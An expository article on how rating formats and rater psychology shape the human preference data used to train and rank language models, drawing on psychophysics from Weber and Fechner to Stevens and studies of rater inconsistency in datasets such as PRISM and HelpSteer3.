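# The psychophysics of human raters and the scales used to collect preference data

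## What a rater's answer measures

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that relates the strength of a stimulus, such as the brightness of a lamp, to what people perceive and report. Companies that build large language models rely on similar reports. They pay people to judge the models' outputs and use these judgments, known as preference data, to train new models and compare finished ones. A rater's answer depends on how good the output is, but also on the wording and layout of the question and on who is answering. Anyone who designs a rating task, or decides whether to trust one, must work out how much of the answer comes from the output.

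The main method for training on such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. Developers start with a model fine-tuned on good example answers. They show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer to a prompt a single number. The fitting pushes the preferred answer's number above the other's. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The same kind of judgment is also used to rank finished models. On Arena, a public website, visitors read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry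 model, a statistical model that infers scores from wins and losses (Arena, *FAQ*).

Part of this work no longer needs people. Programs can often check mathematics or code, and developers train on the results. But Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to RLHF, because the checks do not measure qualities like helpfulness or tone. Recent practice supports this view. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on Nvidia models, describes training with both automatic checks and reward models, using newly collected preference data for chat. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference selection among the tasks it uses workers for.

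### From output to number

A rater reads an output and forms an impression of how good it is, called the output's latent quality to that rater. The rater then turns the impression into a tick, a slider position or a choice, by a rule called the response function. Nobody observes either step directly. Developers code the response as a number, and often average or round it, before using it to train a reward model. If q is the latent quality, f the rater's response function and g the developers' processing, the number used in training is g(f(q)). Developers know g, but they see only the response f(q), not f or q separately, so a low score may come from a poor answer or from a strict rater.

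A rater's impression can be wrong or unstable even before the rater records it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from survey research and psychological testing, in which an observed label is an underlying value plus errors from the item, the rater and the moment. An ambiguous claim can mislead every rater alike. A rater without medical knowledge may mark a true statement about vitamin D and fractures as false every time, while a tired rater may get an easy question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday.

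They tested the model on 500 pairs of sentences, for which annotators decided whether one sentence followed from the other. When they took the consensus label as the truth, errors varied most between items. The standard deviation of the effects on the log-odds of an error was 0.74 for items, 0.30 for annotators and 0.22 for occasions. When they instead counted as errors only the labels that the annotators themselves rejected two months later, errors hardly varied between items (0.05) but varied a great deal between annotators (1.19). These figures do not apply to ratings of quality, which are a different kind of judgment from logical labels. But with quality ratings too, one has to decide whether the task has a single right answer or each rater may have their own before calling a rater mistaken.

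The second case is common when raters judge the quality of a chatbot's answer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the features that a reward model combines into one number, and two careful raters can weigh them differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters may also have no real preference about some content, such as boilerplate greetings or routine facts. It finds that in PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1,500 people, identical content received scores across the entire scale.

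Even when a rater's impression is clear and stable, the score also depends on the response function. Raters may compress part of the scale, so that equal gains in quality bring unequal gains in score, and some raters are stricter than others across the whole scale. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a case where the effects of the response function and of quality are hard to tell apart. Raters compared about 40,000 pairs of model answers on six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The final grades from raters supplied by the company Scale AI peak near "better" on either side, while those from raters supplied by the company Translated, who judged prompts in languages other than English, peak near a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters, explicitly or not, to give firmer verdicts. They also note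 that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave smaller real differences between the answers. Because the two groups judged different prompts, we cannot tell from the grades alone which explanation is right.

### One medical question in six formats

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A warns him that taking ibuprofen regularly can raise his blood pressure and, combined with lisinopril, strain his kidneys. It suggests that he take paracetamol and talk to the pharmacist. Answer B says that both medicines are common and that he can take them together, with food. One of the formats below needs four answers, so C refuses to help and sends him to a doctor, and D gives the same warning as A in far too many words.

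| Format | What the rater does | Possible record | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | Reads one answer and picks a category from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) | A: 4; B: 2 | Ordinal |
| 0 to 100 slider | Reads one answer and sets a marker on a line | A: 82; B: 35 | Cardinal, if equal movements stand for equal differences |
| Pairwise choice | Reads A and B and picks the better | A | Ordinal |
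| Graded preference | Picks the better and marks by how much | A, "much better" | Ordinal, for the answers and for the gaps between them |
| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of A, B, C and D | Best: A; worst: B | Ordinal |
| Magnitude estimation | Learns that B counts as 10 and gives A a number in proportion | A: 40 | Cardinal, if the rater really judges ratios |

Ordinal data give only the order of the outputs, while cardinal data also give the size of the differences. The two "ifs" in the table are needed because a slider records a position to the nearest point even when the rater's judgment is less exact.

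The formats also differ in what they leave out. A pairwise choice yields a winner even when both answers are dangerous, whereas a rating can record that both are bad. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. A best-worst choice among four answers takes two ticks and settles five of the six pairs, leaving open only the order of the two answers not ticked. Designers of comparisons must also decide whether to allow ties. Arena has offered a "tie" button, whereas a scale with an even number of grades forces the rater to lean one way. The terminology can be confusing because Lambert calls graded preference a "Likert scale", a name that others use for ratings of single items with a few labelled points.

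### Why averages need equal steps

A rating of 4 on a five-point scale places an answer above one rated 3, but does not show how far above. If three raters give answer X scores of 3, 3 and 3, and answer Y scores of 2, 2 and 5, both answers average 3. But if the top category represents a large jump in quality, so that the five categories really lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7, then Y averages 3.67 and ranks above X. If the top categories are close together, at 1, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4, then Y averages 2.67 and ranks below X. All three codings preserve the order of the categories, so the ratings alone give no reason to prefer one of them. Averaging the codes 1 to 5 assumes that the steps are equal. The median avoids this assumption and favors X under all three codings, but it ignores the one rater who thought Y excellent.

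Developers still average such codes. For HelpSteer3-Preference, three to five raters judged each pair of answers, with codes of −3, −2 and −1 for preferring one answer and 1, 2 and 3 for preferring the other. Wang and colleagues kept the three codes that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result, so two verdicts of "slightly better" and one of "much better" become "better". Raters could not choose zero, so the step from "A slightly better" to "B slightly better" counts as two units and every other step as one. Wang and colleagues also dropped pairs whose three remaining codes spread over more than two units. Under this rule, two raters who slightly prefer different answers are as far apart as two who prefer the same answer but rate it "slightly better" and "much better".

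*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on a model trained using HelpSteer3, instead numbers the grades from 1 to 6. This reduces the step across the middle to one unit, although nobody asked the raters how large that step was.

The same report also shows how such codes enter the reward. Its reward model, itself a language model, gives each of two answers a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a rank from 1 to 6. While training it, the developers penalise the absolute distance between its scores and the recorded ones, so an error of two points on helpfulness is penalised twice as much as an error of one. Later, when the reward model gives two answers the same helpfulness score, they add 3.5 minus the rank to the first score and subtract it from the second. Two answers that both score 4, with a rank of 2 in favour of the first, end up at 5.5 and 2.5. That three-point gap is larger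 than the two-point gap between answers scored 5 and 3, to which the tiebreak does not apply. The rule may do little harm in practice, as each answer's reward is the average of two such comparisons. Still, it treats a step of preference and a step of helpfulness as the same unit, although no rater equated them.

### Five tests of a format

A format for collecting preferences should at least preserve the order of the outputs, so that the better answer ranks higher on average. Order is enough for some uses, such as best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates several answers to one prompt and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Any reward model that orders the answers correctly will pick the same one.

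Once developers train on the reward, it matters whether the rating format preserves the size of differences between answers. The algorithm maximises average reward minus a penalty for drift, so one large gain can outweigh several small losses, and stretching or shrinking all the gaps changes the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. Errors in the labels can shrink the gaps while leaving the order of answers mostly intact. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 30% of the training pairs of four datasets. The resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy at picking the preferred answer, and most kept over 90%. But as the share of swapped labels rose, the predicted probabilities moved towards one half, which means that the gaps in reward shrank, and measuring accuracy alone would not reveal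 most of that change.

Rewards learned from pairwise data can't be compared across prompts because, as Liu and colleagues show, such data identify only differences in reward. Adding any constant to the rewards of all answers to a given prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The constant is harmless while training compares answers to that one prompt, but it means that a reward of 7 for the ibuprofen answer and 5 for a poem doesn't make the first a better answer than the second. Ratings put both answers on nominally the same scale, but a lenient rater may have scored one and a severe rater the other. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, accepted that risk when they chose a slider. They reasoned that ratings can be converted into rankings but not the reverse, and conceded that a slider is harder for raters to use, adds noise and makes raters less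 comparable with one another.

Judgments of the same item should agree, whether they come from one rater or several. Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 76% for an early project on summaries and 73% for one on general instructions. HelpSteer3-Preference reaches 0.89 on weighted kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. This figure is not comparable with the percentages. Wang and colleagues attribute it partly to their removal of outlying judgments and disputed pairs, so it describes the cleaned dataset better than the raters.

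PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average and produced 68,371 scored answers. That comes to about 23 pence in pay per score, which also covered a long survey. Commercial data cost far more. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000 and expects the buyer to throw out much of the early batches. Cost also depends on the format. Sixteen answers need 16 ratings, but 120 comparisons if every pair is compared. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which uses a model as the judge, needs only 16 comparisons because it arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one only with its neighbours. A designer with human raters can save money in the same way.

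### What the main datasets use

Comparisons have dominated from the start. Early projects collected 64,000 pairs for summaries and 16,000 for WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 dataset, raters used an eight-point graded scale, and the developers reduced each rating to a winner and a loser for training. UltraFeedback, from 2023, used GPT-4 instead of human raters, and its users made pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

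HelpSteer3-Preference uses graded preferences and Arena uses pairwise votes; *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model trained on both. In PRISM, the best-known slider dataset, raters moved a marker between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the underlying score from 1 to 100. *PRISM-X* (2026) builds on their ratings to fit models to individual users. Researchers also still use coarse categories. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts saw several answers side by side and marked each as great, acceptable or unacceptable.

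According to Lambert, most developers train on which response won and which lost, regardless of the scale raters used, and keep the ratings as supplementary information. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all their human preference data along with their collection methods.

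## Checking that raters have a stable judgment to report

Before choosing a format, a designer should find out whether raters answer the same question the same way twice, because no later correction can recover a judgment that a rater never made. The usual method is a test-retest check, in which the same people judge some of the same items again after a delay. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers on language processing, of which only 56 report such a check. Most researchers measure agreement between raters instead, but this cannot distinguish raters who hold firm, differing views from raters who are guessing.

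### Why answers change

Survey researchers encountered this problem first. Zaller and Feldman (1992) report that when interviewers asked the same people the same political question six months apart, only 45% to 55% gave the same answer, and about 30% would have done so by chance. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, attributed such instability to people who have no real opinion but pick an option to be polite. Political scientists call these answers non-attitudes.

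In the extreme case, everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers at random. If a share s of people have a fixed opinion, and random answers match with probability c, the share of matching answers is a = s + (1 − s)c. So s = (a − c)/(1 − c). With a = 0.5 and c = 0.3, s is 0.29, so half the answers match even though fewer than a third of the people have a fixed opinion. Real people fall somewhere in between, but chance alone can still produce a lot of agreement.

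People may also form a real judgment, but only when someone asks. Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that for complex or unfamiliar choices, such as jobs or surgical treatments, people build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. Which considerations stand out depends partly on how the question is worded and how people have to answer it. For example, people who choose one gamble over another often put a higher price on the one they rejected. Unlike someone with a non-attitude, a rater with a constructed preference has reasons for each answer, but those reasons can change, so the same rater may find a chatbot's cautious reply balanced one day and evasive the next.

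Inattention is a simpler problem. An inattentive rater could have formed a judgment but did not read the answer. Such a rater will also make mistakes on items where the right choice is obvious.

Raters who understand "helpful" differently are harder to detect. One may take the word to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, but both will pass a retest because each repeats their own scores. Something similar may have happened in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated the similarity of two model answers on a five-point scale. When raters saw a pair again after a delay, with the answers in reverse order, their second rating was always within one point of the first. This is a loose test, since two random ratings would pass it 52% of the time, but random raters would not pass it every time. Yet different raters agreed poorly on similarity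 of meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.33 for meaning and 0.61 for form. The raters' standards for similarity of meaning seem to have been stable but different from one another's.

### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for these problems in two existing datasets in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (which also circulated as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the title used above). One was PRISM, the slider dataset. The other came from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

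Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the rater had scored two identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with a mean difference of 35. The researchers read and classified each case.

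| Classification | Cases | Mean difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

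PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers used it to test the effect of wording. They judged three of the seven pairs of similar prompts to be equivalent. On these, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In each of the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to seem more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases the rater scored it more than 15 points lower than the milder prompt.

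Ghafouri and colleagues then compared raters using an "inconsistency ratio". For each theme, such as child harm, they divided the variance of a rater's scores by the variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters, those with lower ratios, gave harm scores 13 points higher on average. They report that removing the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict, harmful or harmless, for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in the ratio, so a developer cannot screen for consistency by recruiting people with particular traits.

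### How much of this is instability?

We cannot use the 44 repeats to estimate how often raters contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues picked only cases with a gap of at least 15 points. Kirk and colleagues, who made PRISM, examined a different set of 44 cases in which the same participant scored identical answers, nearly always side by side. They did not select for disagreement, and found a median gap of 1 point and a mean of 5.8. Their participants could use the slider fairly precisely, but scores given in the same minute are little evidence of stability over time.

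Some of the repeats in the table may not come from separate occasions either. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, participants saw two answers from the same model together. One supposed non-attitude, a polite reply to thanks for investment advice that was scored 100 and 50, probably came from such a pair. The 50 also may not be a deliberate rating, since Kirk and colleagues attribute a spike of scores at 50 to participants who did not move the slider. An untouched slider could also explain the 50 for "Hello", though not the 10 and the 100. So inattention may account for some of the non-attitudes.

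The classification depends on the researchers' reading. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, but content type was one of their criteria, so this pattern is weak evidence about the raters.

The figures for similar prompts need a larger correction. To build PluriHarms, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two, so similar prompts may differ in harm by design. Judging by the breakdown in their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues expected the direction in which the scores differed in about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs. Excluding these leaves about 134 inconsistent pairs out of 673, or 20% instead of 35.7%.

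They also state that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs. This cannot be true of the 683 pairs, because in an earlier version of their table only 27% of raters had even one such conflict. The figure seems to come from a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool has about 31 pairs per rater, but raters wrote only about 18 messages each. Most of the pairs must therefore be different answers to the same message, which a rater has good reason to score differently.

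The link between consistency and severity is also doubtful. The inconsistency ratio does not come from a retest, and a rater who carefully separates mild from serious requests within a theme will have a higher ratio than one who scores them all alike. The scale's upper limit can also distort the ratio. Suppose two stable raters judge three prompts on a mild theme and three on a serious one. The first gives 10, 20 and 30, then 60, 80 and 100. The second finds everything 30 points more harmful but cannot go above 100, so gives 40, 50 and 60, then 90, 100 and 100. Averaged over the two themes, the ratio is 0.20 for the first rater and 0.09 for the second, who looks about twice as consistent only because two scores were capped at 100.

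The 18.6% is probably too high as well. In their appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues draw five raters per prompt and call the prompt harmful if its score is above 50. Keeping only the more consistent half of raters flips 17 of 150 verdicts, or 11%. Keeping only the less consistent half flips another 11 verdicts, and the published 18.6% is close to the two combined. Some verdicts would flip anyway because the more consistent half is more severe, and developers can correct for that difference without removing anyone. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing raters makes a reward model better.

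The rewording test is more convincing, and it shows which changes matter for training. For two equivalent questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3 because the individual differences cancelled out. For the two reactor prompts, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and more raters of the same kind would not close that gap. However, the test covers only three pairs, and a single researcher judged them equivalent, so raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor prompts.

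### Could a better model of noise do the job?

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that developers don't need to sort answers into types, because existing statistical models with separate parameters for each rater and each item could allow for such errors. They reply that the types need different treatment because a non-attitude contains no information about a rater's values, while a constructed preference contains some, as long as the wording stays fixed. They add that the errors are not symmetric, since inconsistent raters lean towards leniency.

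This last point is weak, because a parameter for each rater can capture leniency. The first is better, but it is an argument for collecting repeats. With one answer per rater and item, a model needs strong assumptions to separate a firm judgment from a guess. If some raters judge the same item twice, a model can estimate how often they guess.

When raters guess, their random choices shrink the estimated gap in quality, as the swapped labels did in the experiment by Shen and colleagues. The smaller estimate is right if no rater has a preference, but too low if some do. Errors due to wording or position are more dangerous because they can push many raters the same way.

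### Running the check

For routine work, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. A designer should not add many more repeats than needed, since longer work makes raters tired and careless, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns.

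Besides repeating some questions exactly, the designer should reword some without changing what they ask. "Does this response assist the user effectively?" can replace "Is this response helpful?", but a question about accuracy must not become one about accuracy and completeness. In pairwise comparisons, the designer should show some pairs again with the answers swapped. A few clear cases, such as a good answer next to one that only repeats the prompt, help to detect inattention. For ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two scores as consistent if they are within 15 points on a 100-point scale or one point on a five-point scale. A better option is to base the limit on how much attentive raters' scores vary on the clear cases.

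Suppose five raters take part in a pairwise comparison pilot. The table shows how often each rater picked the same answer when a pair was repeated, regardless of where that answer appeared on the screen, and how many clear cases each rater got right.

| Rater | Exact repeats | Question reworded | Answers swapped | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
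| Ben | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Cleo | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Dan | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Eve | 11 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 10 |

Ana has stable judgments. Eve does no better than chance, even on the clear cases, so she is probably not reading. The designer should check how fast she works and whether she understands the task, and otherwise leave out her answers. Dan nearly always picks the answer on the left. He is more consistent than anyone on exact repeats, and only the swapped pairs reveal this habit. Randomizing the order keeps it from favouring one model, but his choices still carry almost no information.

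Ben's result depends on the items. Half of his exact repeats were pairs of greetings and half were pairs of medical advice. He picked the same greeting as before 5 times out of 10, as expected by chance, and the same advice 9 times out of 10. With c = 0.5, the formula above gives a stable share of 0 for greetings and 0.8 for advice. The designer should keep Ben and drop the greetings, or ask only whether each greeting is acceptable. A "tie" button would also help, since Ben may find the greetings equally good, and that judgment is worth recording.

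Cleo's views are stable until the wording changes, which suggests that she constructs her preferences as she answers. The designer can ask her about accuracy, completeness and clarity separately, or tell her which matters most. Either way, her answers will partly reflect the designer's priorities. Slovic describes a similar proposal for surveys on the value of the environment, in which designers would help people build a considered judgment instead of assuming they already have one.

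Suppose another rater, Fay, is exactly as consistent as Ana, but the two pick the same answer on only 11 of 20 pairs. Repeating the pairs won't explain why they disagree. The designer has to ask both raters what they mean by "helpful". If they read the word differently, the instructions need examples. If they understand it the same way but want different things from a chatbot, the disagreement is real and belongs in the data.

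Twenty repeats are enough to spot guessers but not to rank raters. A rater who chooses at random will match on 15 or more of 20 pairs only 2% of the time. But a rater who matches 80% of the time in the long run will match on fewer than 15 in about one pilot out of five.

A poor retest can also mean that raters are still learning the task. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either rater's new scores did with their own old ones, which correlated only moderately. Some improvement in agreement was likely anyway, because the sample included texts on which the raters had first differed by more than 50 points. Still, raters whose scores change and move closer together have probably come to understand the task better. In that case the designer should discard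 the early scores and run the retest again.

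## Why equal gains in quality do not get equal gains in rating

A rater can pass every consistency check and still give two points for one improvement and half a point for another just as large. Psychologists have studied this kind of compression since the nineteenth century, mostly with weights, lights and sounds, because they can measure these with instruments and compare the readings with what people report. Their experiments point to more than one source of compression, and not all of them harm a reward model in the same way.

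### Weber's steps and Fechner's curve

In the 1840s the German physiologist Ernst Weber asked people to compare pairs of weights and pairs of lines. He found that the just noticeable difference, the smallest difference people can reliably detect, grows in proportion to the stimulus, which is now called Weber's law. If a is the first stimulus and a′ is one just noticeably greater, then a′/a = 1 + C, where C is a constant. Experimenters choose what counts as "reliably"; they often require people to be correct 75% of the time when saying which of two items is greater. A stricter criterion makes C larger, but the just noticeable difference remains proportional to the stimulus.

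Suppose C is 2% for lifted weights. Someone who can just notice a change from 100 to 102 grams then needs a change from 1,000 to 1,020 grams to notice a difference. About 35 noticeable steps fit between 100 and 200 grams, but only about five fit between 900 and 1,000.

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics with a book published in 1860, proposed the law S = K log(a/o), where S is the strength of the sensation, a is the strength of the stimulus, o is the weakest stimulus a person can detect, and K is a constant. Each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount of sensation, so each added unit of stimulus adds less sensation than the one before.

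The usual derivation of Fechner's law from Weber's law relies on the unstated assumption that every just noticeable difference feels equally large. Weber's experiments showed which weights people can tell apart, not how big the difference feels. *The Fechnerian Idea* (Dzhafarov and Colonius, 2011) points out that either claim can be true while the other is false.

In 1958 the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Ward Edwards objected to Fechner's mathematics. Fechner had added up noticeable steps by integration, which treats each step as infinitely small, although it has a definite size. In general this gives the wrong scale. Suppose the noticeable step is the square root of the stimulus, so it is 1 at a stimulus of 1 and 10 at a stimulus of 100. Integration gives S = 2√a, where a is the stimulus and S is the sensation. On that scale the step from 1 to 2 adds 0.83 and the step from 100 to 110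 adds 0.98, although the method assumes that they add equal amounts. When Weber's law holds exactly, the error disappears and the logarithm is correct, so the objection applies to Fechner's general method more than to his law.

Dzhafarov and Colonius reply that Fechner had another derivation, forgotten by later writers, that does not use noticeable steps. It assumes that the felt difference between two stimuli depends only on their ratio. Felt differences must also add up, so the difference from a to c equals the difference from a to b plus that from b to c. Only a logarithm meets both conditions. The proof is valid, but its premise is a claim about how large differences feel, which experiments on what people can tell apart cannot confirm.

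The logarithm may have a biological explanation. In *Neural scaling laws for an uncertain world*, Howard and Shankar (2016) show that a nervous system with a limited number of receptors and no prior information about its surroundings should space those receptors at constant ratios over most of the range. This gives fine resolution at low values and coarse resolution at high ones. They extend the argument to number and time, but concede that the neural evidence there is much less precise than for vision.

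### Stevens's power law

The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens used magnitude estimation, in which people heard a tone or saw a light and directly gave a number in proportion to how strong it seemed. *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics* (Stevens, 1958) gives the rule that equal ratios between stimuli produce equal ratios between sensations. Sensation S is then a power function of stimulus intensity a, S = ka^β. The curve flattens if the exponent β is below 1, is straight if β is 1, and steepens if β is above 1.

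The examples below come from Appalachian State University's *Stevens' Power Law*, except for electric shock, where the exponent is from Stevens.

| Sensation | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | 1.26 times as strong |
| Loudness, by sound pressure | 0.67 | 1.59 times |
| Area of a square | 0.7 | 1.62 times |
| Length of a line | 1.0 | 2.00 times |
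| Saltiness | 1.4 | 2.64 times |
| Force of a hand squeeze | 1.7 | 3.25 times |
| Electric shock to the fingers | about 3.5 | about 11 times |

Compression is therefore common but not universal, so we cannot assume that a rater's impression of quality flattens because perceived brightness does. An exponent also depends on the physical unit. Stevens gives about 0.3 for loudness, less than half the figure in the table, but most of the gap comes from a difference in units. Sound energy rises with the square of sound pressure, so an exponent of 0.3 for energy is the same as 0.6 for pressure.

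### Two methods, two curves

Raters of chatbot answers usually pick a category instead of choosing their own numbers, and this changes the shape of the curve. Stevens compared the two methods on nine quantities, such as loudness and heaviness. When he plotted category ratings against magnitude estimates of the same stimuli, the curve flattened at the top every time.

Stevens's explanation in *On the psychophysical law* (1957) is that people space categories according to what they can tell apart. They can detect small differences near the bottom of the range, so they make the categories there narrow. The same difference is harder to detect near the top, so they make those categories wider. Eisler and Montgomery discuss a mathematical version of this idea, which predicts the category scale from the magnitude scale by placing pairs that are equally easy to confuse equally far apart.

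The bend appears when people rate how much of something there is, but category ratings of what kind or where, such as pitch and position, can come out straight. Length has an exponent of 1 in magnitude estimation, yet Stevens lists it among the quantities whose category ratings bend. If the magnitude estimates are right, people see the lengths of lines without compression and then compress them when they sort the lines into categories.

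A slider would not necessarily help. Stevens had people move markers along a steel bar to show how far apart sounds or weights seemed. People judge position on a bar evenly, but their spacing of the markers showed the same bias as their category ratings.

*On scales of sensation* (Marks, 1974) collected dozens of exponents for loudness. The median was 0.54 for methods in which people judge ratios, such as magnitude estimation, and 0.27 for methods in which they judge intervals, such as category rating. Since 0.27 is half of 0.54, a typical interval scale is roughly the square root of a typical ratio scale. Two sounds with magnitudes of 4 and 16 on the ratio scale would be at about 2 and 4 on the interval scale.

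Psychologists disagreed about which curve, if either, shows the sensation itself. Stevens held that ratio methods show it if the results of many experiments are averaged. Norman Anderson defended ratings, under specific experimental conditions. Sceptics trusted neither. Marks argued that both are valid, but that ratio methods measure how intense a sensation is, while interval methods measure how dissimilar two sensations are. For example, a listener may give three sounds loudness values of 1, 2 and 3 but say the two gaps are unequal, because the second sound seems more like the third than like the first.

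Marks's view explains why the methods disagree, but the factor of two is only an average. Exponents for loudness varied about twofold among the ratio experiments and threefold among the interval experiments, and the two groups overlapped. Exponents also shifted with the range of sounds and the procedure. Even under identical conditions, one person's exponent could be twice another's, so we should not expect one correction to fit every rater.

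Stewart and Chater, in *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes*, question whether people have a single scale of loudness. Twenty students identified the loudness of tones and hisses in a mixed series. Their answers were pulled towards the loudness of the previous sound, but less so when that sound was of the other type, which suggests that people do not place tones and hisses on a common scale. If so, a rater might also lack a common scale for the quality of medical advice and poems. But in a companion experiment this reduction appeared only when each type of sound stayed in the same ear, so Stewart and Chater trace it to an early stage of hearing. It may therefore not extend to judgments of text.

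### The limit on absolute judgment

People also find it hard to place an item on a scale without another to compare it with. In an absolute identification task, experimenters number a set of tones from quietest to loudest, play one at a time and ask the listener for its number. They measure performance in bits. A listener who always gives the right number transmits two bits when there are four equally likely tones and three bits when there are eight.

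Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, review decades of absolute identification experiments with tones, tastes, lengths and colours. As experimenters add items, the information transmitted rises at first and then levels off. Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, put this limit at just over two bits, which corresponds to naming four or five items without error.

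People hit this limit even when they can tell every neighbouring pair apart perfectly, so poor eyesight or hearing does not explain it. They may name items 5 and 6 almost without error when these are the only two, but confuse them in a set of ten. Spacing the items more widely helps little once neighbours are distinguishable. In one experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe, tones between 420 and 563 hertz gave nearly the same results as tones between 363 and 652 hertz. Long practice brings only small gains in most experiments. People do best with the smallest and largest items, partly because a mistake at either end of the range can go in only one direction.

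The two-bit figure does not carry over directly to ratings of text. Raters do not learn a numbered set of answers, and quality has many aspects, whereas the tones differ in only one. Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, note that people can recognise thousands of complex objects. But raters who must reduce an answer to one number may face a difficulty similar to that of people identifying tones. They may see at once that answer X is better than answer Y when the two appear together, yet give both a 4 when they appear an hour apart. Adding points to the scale would not by itself fix this.

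#### Do people compare with the last item or with memory?

Stewart and colleagues explain the limit with a relative judgment model, in which people keep no lasting record of how loud each tone is and instead compare the current tone with the previous one. If the experimenter has just revealed that the last tone was number 4, and this one seems two steps louder, they answer 6. Traces of earlier differences bias the estimate, which is how the model explains the influence of recent items found in nearly every such task. The model also reproduces the limit itself and people's greater accuracy with tones at the ends of the range.

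Guest and colleagues tested the central step by asking people to perform it. Participants saw lines of eight possible lengths, one at a time, and reported how many steps longer or shorter each was than the last. They did this badly. When the researchers used these reports to predict which lines people should identify best, they got the reverse of the pattern found in ordinary identification. When participants instead matched a line against all eight lengths on the same screen, they did best near the ends of the range and made similar confusions, as in ordinary identification. Guest and colleagues conclude that people probably compare each item with examples in memory.

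This counts against the relative model but does not refute it, because people may make a comparison without being able to report its size. Memory models that store examples have a problem too, because they do not yet reproduce the pull from recent items. Guest and colleagues say the model that covers the most findings is SAMBA, a hybrid in which people hold the two ends of the range in memory and sometimes use the previous item in place of one of them. They see slightly more evidence for some form of absolute memory but call the matter contentious. Kent had earlier helped to develop one of the memory models.

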